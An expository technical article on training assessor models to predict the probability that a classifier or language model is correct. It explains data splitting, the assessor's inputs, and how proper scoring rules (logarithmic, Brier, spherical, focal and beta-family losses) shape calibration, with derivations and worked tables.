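# Proper scoring rules as training targets for predicting whether a classifier will be correct

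## The task of estimating the chance that a classifier is right

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam. Its overall accuracy, say 85%, doesn't show which answers are wrong. One way to address this is to train a second model, called an assessor, to estimate the probability that the first model, called the base classifier, is right in each case. The base classifier can also be a language model, if its answers can be marked right or wrong.

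Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize a loss. Because an assessor outputs a probability, the natural losses are scoring rules, which assign a loss to a stated probability once the outcome is known. If the assessor outputs 0.9, the loss is small when the base classifier is right and large when it is wrong. The choice of rule determines how large, which affects what the assessor learns. The rules in common use are strictly proper, meaning that the expected loss is lowest only when the stated probability equals the true one.

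### Origins of the idea

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the term "assessor" in *Training on the Test Set*. They objected that evaluations reduce many individual results to a few averages, and proposed using the individual results as training data instead. Their assessor is an estimator R̂(r | π, μ) of the result r that a system with profile π will get on a problem described by μ. They wanted every deployed AI system to come with one. With a single base classifier, π is constant and can be dropped, so the assessor becomes a function a(x) that estimates P(y = 1 | x), where x is the features of the instance and the correctness label y is 1 if the base classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong.

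Models that predict another model's errors existed before the name did. Ortega, Koppel and Argamon (2001), in *Arbitrating among competing classifiers using learned referees*, trained a "referee" for each of several classifiers to describe where that classifier was reliable, then answered each new case with the classifier most reliable in that region. By then, speech recognition researchers had been estimating the confidence of their systems for some years. Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, applied the practice to a tool that suggests the next few words to a human translator. They trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that a suggestion was correct, using the translation model's own probability for the suggestion and features such as the length and difficulty of the source sentence. The training loss was the negative log-likelihood,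 also called the logarithmic score. The 2022 proposal widened the scope so that one estimator could cover many systems and draw on existing evaluation results.

### Building the training data

König, Hoos and van Rijn (2020), in *Towards Algorithm-Agnostic Uncertainty Estimation*, built a pipeline of this kind for 45 public datasets. They randomly split each dataset into 56% for training the base classifier, 19% for training the second model (the assessor) and 25% for the final test. If a loan application fell in the 19%, the base classifier, trained on other applications, would predict whether the borrower repaid. If it predicted repayment but the records showed a default, the correctness label would be 0; if the borrower had repaid, the label would be 1. The assessor's training data would pair the application's features with this label instead of the original category, repaid or defaulted.

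Once every application in the 19% has gone through the same steps, an ordinary learning algorithm can fit a function from features to labels. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that any standard binary classifier will do, from a random forest to a fine-tuned language model. For a new application, the fitted assessor might output 0.72 without using the true outcome, which is not yet known.

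Marking is easy when the right answer is a category or a fixed string. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) had language models reformat dates, names and email addresses, and scored an output 1 only if it matched the target exactly. Longer answers need a judge. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had models write paragraph-length responses to exam questions, and another model graded them using the true answers. An assessor trained on such grades learns to predict the judge's grades, including the mistaken ones.

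The 56/19 split matters because classifiers do better on the data they were trained on. Suppose a classifier is right on 99.9% of its training set and 85% of new data. An assessor fitted to the classifier's results on the training set would learn to output about 0.999 nearly everywhere, but its average output on new cases should be 0.85. It would also have few errors to learn from, since 10,000 training rows would contain only 10, compared with 1,500 in 10,000 new rows. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes assessors as models trained on a system's evaluation results from data not used to train that system.

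Setting data aside is a problem when there is little of it, and cross-validation avoids the need to do so. A tool by Seewald and Frank for the Weka machine-learning toolkit uses ten folds by default. It trains the base classifier on nine tenths of the data, labels its predictions on the remaining tenth as right or wrong, and rotates until every instance has a label from a classifier that was not trained on it. The drawback is that the labels describe ten slightly different classifiers, each trained on a little less data than the final one.

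In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) used the base network's own training set to train a second network to predict the probability that the base network gives to the true class. This probability can vary from case to case even where nearly every answer is right, so it provides information that correctness labels do not when they are almost all 1.

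An assessor's own training and test sets can also overlap. Zhou and colleagues pooled results from 26 language models, many of which had attempted the same instances several times with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. Splitting the data by individual result could have put one model's attempt at an instance in the training set and another model's attempt at it in the test set. An assessor could then score well by memorizing which instances most models get wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept all results for an instance in the same set, which gave 194,000 training records and 38,000 test records. Xiao and colleagues did the same for questions that several models had answered.

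### What the assessor gets as input

In the loan example, the assessor receives only the application. It could also receive the base classifier's answer, or values from the base classifier's internal computation. This choice changes what the assessor estimates, because the success probability of an instance is the share of correct answers among all instances that look the same to the assessor. The more information the assessor receives, the fewer instances look the same. For a type of exam question that a model gets right seven times in ten, an input-only assessor might correctly output 0.7. An assessor that also receives the answer might correctly output 0.95 for one answer to such a question and 0.1 for another.

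Input-only assessors can run before the base classifier does, which avoids running a large model on a case where it will probably fail. In *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) bar assessors from using the model's output. They want to avoid those runs and also to prevent persuasive but wrong answers from misleading the assessor. They do allow assessors to use the model's internal activations on the question. Under their stricter definition, a model that checks finished answers is a verifier rather than an assessor.

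Assessors that see the classifier's answer have more information than those that see only the question. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict whether other models had answered multiple-choice questions correctly. Adding the letter of the chosen answer to the question raised the assessor's accuracy by 4 percentage points when it had trained on one model's record, and by 7 when it had trained on the records of eight. The letter helps because the assessor can use its own knowledge of the subject to judge the answer. Adding the full wording of the response raised accuracy further, so the way a model phrases an answer also carries evidence about whether it is right.

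*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the answer-aware design to decide whether to show an answer or return "I don't know". The original model produces four candidate answers to each training question, giving 8,000 labeled examples, and a separate scorer learns from the question and candidate alone. The scorer's probabilities are then adjusted using a held-out set. *LLM Microscope* (2025) adds the model's activations to the question and answer as inputs. Both designs use the reference answer only to create the label, not as an input to the assessor.

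A model's activations can help predict whether it will be right even before it answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the last token of each question and averaged them separately over questions the model went on to get right and wrong. They then ranked new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. They measured the ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct case ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. On trivia questions like those in training, an assessor using only the text did slightly better. On questions about the countries of cities and the birth years of notable people, the activation method beat the best alternative by 5 to 22 points. Neither approach worked on school mathematics problems. The activation method outputs a ranking score, which would need a further step to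 become a probability.

### Why a probability, and why a second model

A yes-or-no prediction of correctness has a built-in threshold, and different users need different thresholds. Suppose the loss from acting on a wrong answer is four times the loss from sending a right one to a person for review. For an answer with success probability p, the average loss is then 4(1 − p) if it is accepted and p if it is sent to review, so accepting is better only when p is above 0.8. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, give the general rule that the threshold is the loss from a false positive divided by the combined loss from one false positive and one false negative. For a user whose losses are in the ratio 19 to 1, the threshold is 0.95. An assessor that outputs a probability can serve both users, since each can apply their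 own threshold. A yes-or-no predictor built for accuracy may not help either of them, because if every success probability lies between 0.6 and 0.97, it is most accurate when it always outputs "yes".

The threshold rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting and applies to groups of forecasts. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920, in which rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. Those forecasts were somewhat too low, though 15 cases are too few to be strong evidence.

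Many classifiers already output a probability for the category they choose, but it is often higher than the chance that the choice is right. Silva Filho and colleagues report that many learning algorithms produce overconfident models unless training includes steps to prevent it. Some classifiers output a number that was never designed as a probability of being right. A random forest, for instance, typically outputs the share of its decision trees that voted for the category. For language models, Pacchiardi and colleagues report that the methods for extracting confidence agree poorly with one another and that training on human feedback makes them worse.

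A second model can correct these numbers and add evidence that the base classifier does not use. König and colleagues gave theirs four extra measures, including the share of an instance's nearest neighbours whose class differs from the predicted one. On datasets left out of training, it caught 28% of errors using only the classifier's own score, 49% using the score and the extra measures, and 43% using only the extra measures. König and colleagues optimised the model to flag errors, not to output accurate probabilities, so the results show that the extra measures help detect errors but not how well calibrated an assessor built on them would be.

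The size of the gain depends on how good the original confidence was. At a threshold that kept 80% of correct suggestions, the probability from Gandrabur and Foster's weakest translation model rejected 66% of wrong suggestions, and their network raised this to 77%. For a better-trained translation model, the network raised the rate only from 74.7% to 75.6%, and a simpler version of the network did worse than the model's own probability. Zhou and colleagues found GPT-3's own confidence slightly more accurate than their assessor's estimates on the reformatting tasks, though getting that confidence requires running GPT-3 first. A model also has no obvious advantage in judging itself. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer exam questions correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's were right 78.2%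 of the time.

### Three scoring rules

Let p be the assessor's stated probability that the base classifier is right, and let q be the probability this gives to what actually happened: q = p if the base classifier was right and q = 1 − p if it was wrong. With lower values better, the three standard scores are:

- Logarithmic score: −ln q
- Brier score: (p − y)², which equals (1 − q)²
- Spherical score: 1 − q / √(q² + (1 − q)²)

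*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) uses the opposite convention, in which higher scores are better. Its logarithmic score is ln q, its spherical score is the fraction above without the "1 −", and its quadratic score for two outcomes is 1 minus twice the Brier score. The best probability to state is the same under both conventions, because the scores differ only in sign, scale and an added constant.

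| Stated probability | Logarithmic, right | Logarithmic, wrong | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Spherical, right | Spherical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.006 | 0.890 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.00005 | 0.990 |

The scales differ, so a logarithmic loss of 0.7 and a Brier loss of 0.7 are not comparable. Each column shows how a rule's loss changes as confidence grows. When the base classifier is wrong, raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the logarithmic loss but increases the Brier loss by only about a fifth and the spherical loss by about a ninth. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, while the other two never exceed 1.

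Training minimises the average of these losses over all the assessor's rows. The averages also measure the harm done by taking labels from the base classifier's training set. If the base classifier is right on 85% of new cases, an assessor that outputs 0.999 for every case has an average logarithmic loss of 1.04, compared with 0.42 for one that outputs 0.85. The average Brier losses are 0.150 for the first assessor and 0.128 for the second.

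In all of this, the scoring rule is the assessor's loss, computed from the assessor's own probability and the correctness label. A scoring rule can instead define the assessor's target. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues score the base classifier's probabilities on each instance and train the assessor to predict that score. *Beyond the high score* (2025) classes this task as regression.

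## Why a strictly proper rule leads to the true success probability

An assessor is trained only on ones and zeros but is meant to output probabilities. Whether these match the true success rates depends on where the expected loss is lowest. Let p now be the true probability that the base classifier is right on a group of instances the assessor cannot distinguish, and let q be the probability the assessor predicts for them. The expected loss of predicting q is then p times the loss for a right answer plus (1 − p) times the loss for a wrong one.

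### Finding the minimum

For the logarithmic score, the expected loss and its derivative with respect to q are:

- L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)
- L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator q(1 − q) is positive whenever q lies between 0 and 1, so the derivative has the same sign as q − p. The loss falls as q rises toward p and increases once q has passed it, which leaves q = p as the only minimum. The Brier score gives the same answer with less algebra:

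- B(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
- B′(q) = −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

The two derivatives differ only in the factor multiplying q − p, which determines how heavily each rule penalises an error of a given size.

The problem of getting honest probabilities first arose with human forecasters. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the general condition. Training an assessor does not depend on honesty. The optimiser adjusts the assessor's parameters to lower the average loss, which under a strictly proper rule moves its prediction toward the true success probability p. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, other predictions can tie with p for the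 lowest expected loss.

### Two losses without this property

Minimizing absolute error, |q − y|, does not generally lead to the true probability p. The expected loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which at p = 0.7 equals 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q increases, so the best report is 1. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows more generally that the best report is 1 when p is at least one half and 0 otherwise. An assessor trained to the minimum of this loss would therefore report only 0 or 1.

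Rewarding the assessor with the probability it gave to the actual outcome has the same flaw, because with two outcomes that reward is 1 minus the absolute error. Brehmer and Gneiting also show that replacing the stated probability with the best report under that probability turns the score into the misclassification rate. This rate is proper but not strictly proper. At p = 0.7, it gives the same expected loss for 0.7, 0.51 and 0.99, so an assessor trained on it cannot learn which of them is true.

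Focal loss is a more important case because many people train classifiers with it. It also has a reputation for working well when one class is rare, which makes it tempting for an assessor whose base classifier seldom errs. Focal loss multiplies the logarithmic score by a factor that shrinks as the assessor gives the actual outcome a higher probability. The loss is −(1 − q)^γ ln q if the base classifier is right and −q^γ ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, where γ is a setting chosen in advance, often 2. Setting γ to 0 gives the logarithmic score, but Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0.

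The table gives expected losses when the true success probability is 0.7. The lowest value in each column is in the row for the best report.

| Stated probability | Logarithmic | Brier | Absolute error | Focal (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| 0.58 | 0.642 | 0.224 | 0.468 | 0.155 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.420 | 0.199 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 | 0.560 |
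| 1 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.300 | infinite |

With two outcomes, focal loss moves the best report toward 0.5. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, use the example of a combination of features that occurs 100 times in the training data, 80 of them positive. Predicting 0.8 for this combination minimizes any strictly proper loss, whereas predicting about 0.63 minimizes focal loss with γ = 2. Other values of γ can move the minimum anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8.

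This shift matters to a user who accepts answers only above 0.8. At the focal minimum, an answer with a success probability of 0.9 gets an output of about 0.69, and the user sends it to review although accepting it would be better. Only answers with success probabilities above roughly 0.976 would pass. The order of the cases survives, however, and so does the side of one half on which each falls. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived a formula that recovers the true probability from the focal minimum. For two outcomes it is

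p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^γ · ((1 − q) − γq ln q) / (q − γ(1 − q) ln(1 − q))).

Komisarenko and Kull show that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied after this correction. The raw outputs of an assessor trained with focal loss therefore should not be read as probabilities, but the correction converts them into probabilities.

### From one group to every instance

Training sets mix instances with different features x and different success probabilities p(x). The average loss over the population is the sum of the expected losses at each x, weighted by how often that x occurs. If the assessor can set its output at each x separately, it minimizes the average by minimizing the expected loss at every x. Under a strictly proper rule, this means outputting p(x).

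Suppose half the questions on an exam are about history, where a model is right 90% of the time, and half are about law, where it is right 60% of the time. An assessor that outputs 0.75 for every question has an average Brier loss of 0.1875. If it outputs 0.9 for history and 0.6 for law, the average drops to 0.165, and no other pair of outputs does better.

Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem that a rule is strictly proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of features and outcomes, minimising the average score recovers the conditional distribution of the outcome given the features. The argument above shows that strictly proper rules have this property. To see why other rules lack it, suppose that under some rule a false q has an expected loss as low as the true p. In a population where all instances have the same features and succeed with probability p, minimising the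 average could then lead to q. The theorem does not cover feature values that never occur in the population, because the assessor's output for them has no effect on the average.

This argument doesn't require seeing the same x twice. *How to show a probabilistic model is better* (Chakraborty, Das and Lavoie, 2015) describes the typical case, in which each of many different situations gives a single outcome and none of the true probabilities can be observed. The average score still estimates the expected loss. With the logarithmic score, minimising that average is maximum likelihood estimation.

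### Entropy and regret

Expanding the expected Brier loss and collecting terms splits it in two:

B(q) = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part depends only on p, so the assessor cannot change it by stating a different number. It is called the entropy of the rule. The second part, the divergence, is the regret: the extra expected loss from stating q instead of p. The logarithmic score splits in the same way once −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is added and subtracted:

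L(q) = [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first bracket is the Shannon entropy, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If p = 0.7 and the assessor states 0.9, the expected Brier loss is 0.25, of which 0.21 is entropy and 0.04 is regret. The expected logarithmic loss is 0.765, of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.154 is regret.

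Even a perfect assessor would average a loss of 0.611 on these cases, so a high average loss does not prove that an assessor is bad. But when two assessors are scored on the same instances, their average losses include the same entropy term, which cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this makes it possible to compare how far each assessor is from the true success probabilities without knowing those probabilities.

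Entropy also determines the rule. McCarthy's 1956 result, which Leonard Savage developed in 1971, characterises all the proper rules for a finite set of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave it a rigorous form and extended it to general outcomes. They treat scores as rewards, so their theorem has a convex function where the version for losses has a concave one. For two outcomes and a smooth entropy H, a rule is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave and the losses are:

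- H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q) if the base classifier is right
- H(q) − qH′(q) if it is wrong

Putting H(q) = q(1 − q) into these expressions gives (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score.

Weighting the two losses by p and 1 − p gives an expected loss of H(q) + (p − q)H′(q), which is the height at p of the tangent to the curve H at q. Because H is strictly concave, it lies below each of its tangents except at the point where they touch. The tangent at q is therefore above the curve at p unless q = p, and the gap between them is the regret. For the Brier score, the tangent at q = 0.9 touches the curve at a height of 0.09 and has a slope of −0.8, so its height at p = 0.7 is 0.25, the loss in the example above.

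Strict concavity alone does not make a rule proper. When the assessor states the true probability p, absolute error has an expected loss of 2p(1 − p), which is strictly concave and twice the Brier entropy. But its lines are not tangent to this curve. The line for a stated 0.7 has a slope of −0.4, while the tangent at 0.7 has a slope of −0.8, so the line cuts through the curve and runs below it between 0.5 and 0.7. If the true probability is 0.6, stating 0.7 gives a lower expected loss (0.46) than stating 0.6 (0.48).

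Every strictly concave function generates a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules. The expected loss under each one is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true success probability.

### What the probability refers to

Many base classifiers are deterministic, so they always give the same output for the same input. If the correct answer is also fixed, as it is for an arithmetic sum, the classifier is either always right or always wrong on a given input, and it is not obvious what a success probability of 0.8 could mean.

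Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by true randomness from uncertainty caused by not knowing something that affects the outcome. A language model that samples its answers adds some randomness, since it may answer the same question correctly in seven runs out of ten. For a deterministic classifier, the uncertainty comes from information missing from the inputs. Two loan applications can be identical and get the same prediction, though one borrower repays and the other defaults. An assessor that sees only the application has to give both predictions the same probability of being correct.

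Silva Filho and colleagues quote the Met Office, the British weather service, as explaining that tomorrow's chance of rain refers to all days with conditions like tomorrow's. An assessor's predicted probability of success likewise refers to all cases with the same values for every feature it receives.

Giving the assessor more features changes the success probability and can lower the lowest possible loss. Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 cases that look alike. A new feature divides them into 500 cases with 480 right answers and 500 with 320. The success probability of 0.8 becomes 0.96 in one group and 0.64 in the other, and the lowest possible Brier loss falls from 0.16 to about 0.134. Entropy is therefore the lowest possible loss only for a given set of inputs, and an assessor that has reached it can improve only by receiving more information.

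### Conditions for the guarantee

The theorem concerns the average loss over a whole population, but a training set is only a sample. When every row has different features, a sufficiently flexible assessor can minimise its training loss, reaching zero, by memorising the labels and outputting 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Such outputs would be badly overconfident on new cases. Komisarenko and Kull use this difference between the population and the training set to explain why focal loss, though improper, often produces classifiers that are better calibrated on test data. Focal loss pulls predictions toward 0.5, which offsets some of the overconfidence.

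The opposite problem is a model that is too inflexible. The theorem needs an assessor that can output p(x) at every x. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show that a restricted one can be badly miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Their example has a single feature and two equally common labels. Cases labeled 0 are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and cases labeled 1 from −1 to 3. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 0 below −1, exactly 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest logarithmic loss climbs from about 0.19 to 0.81 between −1 and 1. Every case that gets an output in that range therefore has a true probability of 0.5. The model could output a constant 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be higher.

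A predictor can be calibrated without finding p(x) everywhere. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs would lower the expected loss. The logistic curve is not perfectly calibrated, because replacing every output between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5 lowers its loss. A decision tree can assign any probability to each leaf, so it should be perfectly calibrated if training has minimised the expected loss over those leaf probabilities alone.

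Training also has to get close to the minimum loss, which is not guaranteed for a neural network. The true success probability p must also not depend on the assessor's prediction, but it can when a model predicts its own success.

### When the marking is wrong

So far y has been the truth about whether the base classifier was right. In practice it is what a marking procedure recorded. Suppose the procedure marks correct answers wrong at rate a and wrong answers right at rate b. An answer with success probability p then gets a label of 1 with probability

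m = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this formula for error rates that can vary by instance. A strictly proper loss computed from the recorded labels has its minimum at m, not p. With p = 0.9, a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the assessor learns 0.81 + 0.005 = 0.815. More data does not move this estimate toward 0.9, because 0.815 is the correct probability of being marked right.

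At these error rates the outputs can only range from 0.05 to 0.9, so a user with a threshold of 0.95 would reject every answer, even those certain to be right. The outputs are too low for success probabilities above b/(a + b), here one third, and too high for those below it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in overall accuracy when a language model marks the answers. If the model rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is too high when the true figure is below 75% and too low when it is above that.

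Errors on this scale are plausible. In *TinyV* (2025), two language models agreed that 38.5% of 226,000 responses marked wrong by a rule-based checker were correct. The most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation. That percentage is a share of the rejected answers, not the rate a, which can be much smaller. In the example with p = 0.9, 10% of correct answers are marked wrong, but they make up 49% of the answers marked wrong.

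Few researchers measure these rates. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used automatic marking, and only 14 of those checked it against human judgments.

If a and b are the same for all instances and add up to less than 1, m rises steadily with p, so the errors change the probabilities but not the ranking. If a + b = 1, the label carries no information about correctness. If the rates vary between instances, the ranking can change too. Suppose a marker rejects 30% of correct long answers but 5% of correct short ones, and accepts 5% of wrong answers of either length. A long answer with a success probability of 0.9 then has m = 0.635, below the 0.68 of a short answer with a success probability of 0.7. Menon and colleagues show that some kinds of varying error preserve the ranking, such as when marking is equally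 likely to err in either direction and is least reliable where p is nearest to 0.5.

When the rates are known, the formula p = (m − b)/(1 − a − b) recovers p, converting 0.815 back to 0.9. The alternative is to correct the loss during training. For noisy weather observations, Brehmer and Gneiting suggest adding the same noise to the forecast before scoring it. For an assessor, that means computing the score from q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b instead of q. The loss is then lowest only at q = p, where this quantity equals m.

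Both corrections need estimates of a and b, which come from answers that people and the automatic marker have both judged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 such answers were enough to estimate a model's overall accuracy with an interval 0.1 wide. Correcting an assessor is harder if the error rates vary between kinds of instance, because each kind then needs its own estimates of a and b.

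## How the logarithmic and Brier scores weigh errors differently

Under either score, the expected loss is lowest when the assessor states the true success probability. An assessor with limited data or a limited form can't do that for every instance, and the score then affects which errors remain. The difference comes from the factor that multiplies q − p in the derivative of the expected loss, where p is the true success probability and q the stated one. This factor is the weight function:

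- Logarithmic score: w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q))
- Brier score: w(q) = 2

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that for every smooth proper rule, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the forecast q has the form (q − p)w(q), where p is the true probability. The rule is strictly proper exactly when the weight w is positive almost everywhere. They list the Brier weight as 1, which corresponds to half the usual Brier score and leaves the best fit unchanged. The logarithmic weight is 4 at q = 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99.

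### Scores as sums of decision losses

The weight function also has a practical meaning. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs 10, and having a person review an answer, right or wrong, costs 1. Accepting an answer that is right with probability p costs 10(1 − p) on average, so the user should accept it when p is above 0.9. The threshold formula from Silva Filho and colleagues gives the same threshold if it uses net costs. Accepting a wrong answer costs 9 more than reviewing it, reviewing a right answer costs 1 more than accepting it, and 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

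A user with different costs has a different threshold, c. Dividing each user's two net costs by their sum puts all users on one scale, where accepting a wrong answer costs c and reviewing a right one costs 1 − c. The assessor's output affects this user only by being above or below c. If p and q are on the same side of c, the user makes the best decision despite the error. If c lies between them, the user makes the worse decision and loses |p − c| on average.

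A proper score adds up these decision losses over all thresholds, giving each threshold the weight w(c):

- Loss if the base classifier is right: ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = q to 1
- Loss if it is wrong: ∫ c w(c) dc, from c = 0 to q

With w(c) = 2, the integrals are (1 − q)² and q², the two values of the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), the two values of the logarithmic score.

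This result grew out of work on educational testing. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted students to state how probable they thought each answer was, and looked for scoring systems that gave students the best expected score for answering honestly. For questions with two possible answers, they found the necessary and sufficient condition for such a system and a way to generate a practically unlimited number of them. After Savage's 1971 work, Mark Schervish gave the theory its most general form in 1989. Buja and colleagues then interpreted the integral as a mixture of misclassification losses with different costs.

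Regret is a similar sum, but only over the thresholds between p and q, because the error changes decisions only for users with those thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score concentrates its weight near 0 and 1. The logarithmic score gives thresholds from 0.99 to 0.999 a total weight of 2.31, slightly more than the 2.20 it gives to those from 0.5 to 0.9. The Brier totals for these ranges are 0.018 and 0.8.

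### Rare failures

The table shows the regret for four errors.

| True probability | Stated probability | Brier regret | Logarithmic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.0016 | 0.0247 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.00008 | 0.0141 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |

An error of 0.04 in the stated probability has the same Brier regret wherever it occurs, but its logarithmic regret is nearly eight times as large when the true probability is 0.99 as when it is 0.50. Stating 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99 understates the failure rate tenfold. This error has the same Brier regret as stating 0.509 when the true probability is 0.5, but the same logarithmic regret as stating about 0.583.

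This matters most when the base classifier seldom errs. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of cases in one half of the data and 1.9% in the other, for an overall failure rate of 1%. An assessor that outputs 0.99 for every case misses this 19-fold difference. Learning the difference would lower its expected logarithmic loss by about 9%, from 0.0560 to 0.0510, but its expected Brier loss by only 0.8%, from 0.00990 to 0.00982. Someone watching the average Brier loss could easily overlook the improvement.

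### The beta family

Buja and colleagues place the common rules in a family with two parameters, α and β:

w(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1)

Setting both parameters to 0 gives the logarithmic score, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier score. Setting both to −1/2 gives the rule implicit in boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers. As both parameters grow together, the rule approaches the ordinary misclassification rate. The spherical score is outside the family, but its weight function is also the negative second derivative of its entropy. The table compares the weights at several thresholds, scaled to 1 at 0.5.

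| Rule | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting (α = β = −1/2) | 1 | 4.6 | 127 | 3,959 |
| Logarithmic (α = β = 0) | 1 | 2.8 | 25 | 250 |
| Brier (α = β = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Beta (α = β = 2) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Unequal values of α and β shift the weight towards low or high probabilities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events under each of five strictly proper rules. One rule used α = 2 and β = 8, which emphasises low probabilities. The resulting models differed in calibration.

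Someone who knows which threshold matters can choose the parameters to suit it, which Buja and colleagues call tailoring. Setting α/(α + β) equal to the threshold centers the weight there, and raising both parameters in proportion concentrates it. For the user with a threshold of 0.9, α = 18 and β = 2 would give weights with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.065. The weight at 0.5 would be less than 1/4,000 of the weight at 0.9, so training would do little to help the assessor distinguish answers with a 0.4 chance of being right from those with a 0.6 chance, but this user would send both to review anyway.

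Putting all the weight on 0.9 would make the loss flat on each side of that threshold, so training would get no signal from small changes in the output. Users also seldom know their costs exactly, which Buja and colleagues give as a reason to spread the weight over a range of plausible thresholds. They suggest using cross-validation to choose the width of that range.

### What a single mistake does during training

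Logistic regression and most neural networks first compute an unrestricted number z and then convert it into a probability with the sigmoid function, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training works by changing z, so the size of each correction depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to z. For one case with correctness label y, the derivative with respect to q is (q − y)w(q). The slope of the sigmoid adds a factor of q(1 − q), which gives:

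- Logarithmic score: q − y
- Brier score: 2(q − y)q(1 − q)

The slope of the sigmoid cancels the logarithmic weight but remains in the Brier gradient. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) finds that, for a broad class of losses, the gradient is the log-likelihood gradient times a function that has the same value at z and −z. For the Brier score, that function is 2q(1 − q).

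When the base classifier is wrong, the gradients are:

| Stated probability | Logarithmic gradient | Brier gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.296 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

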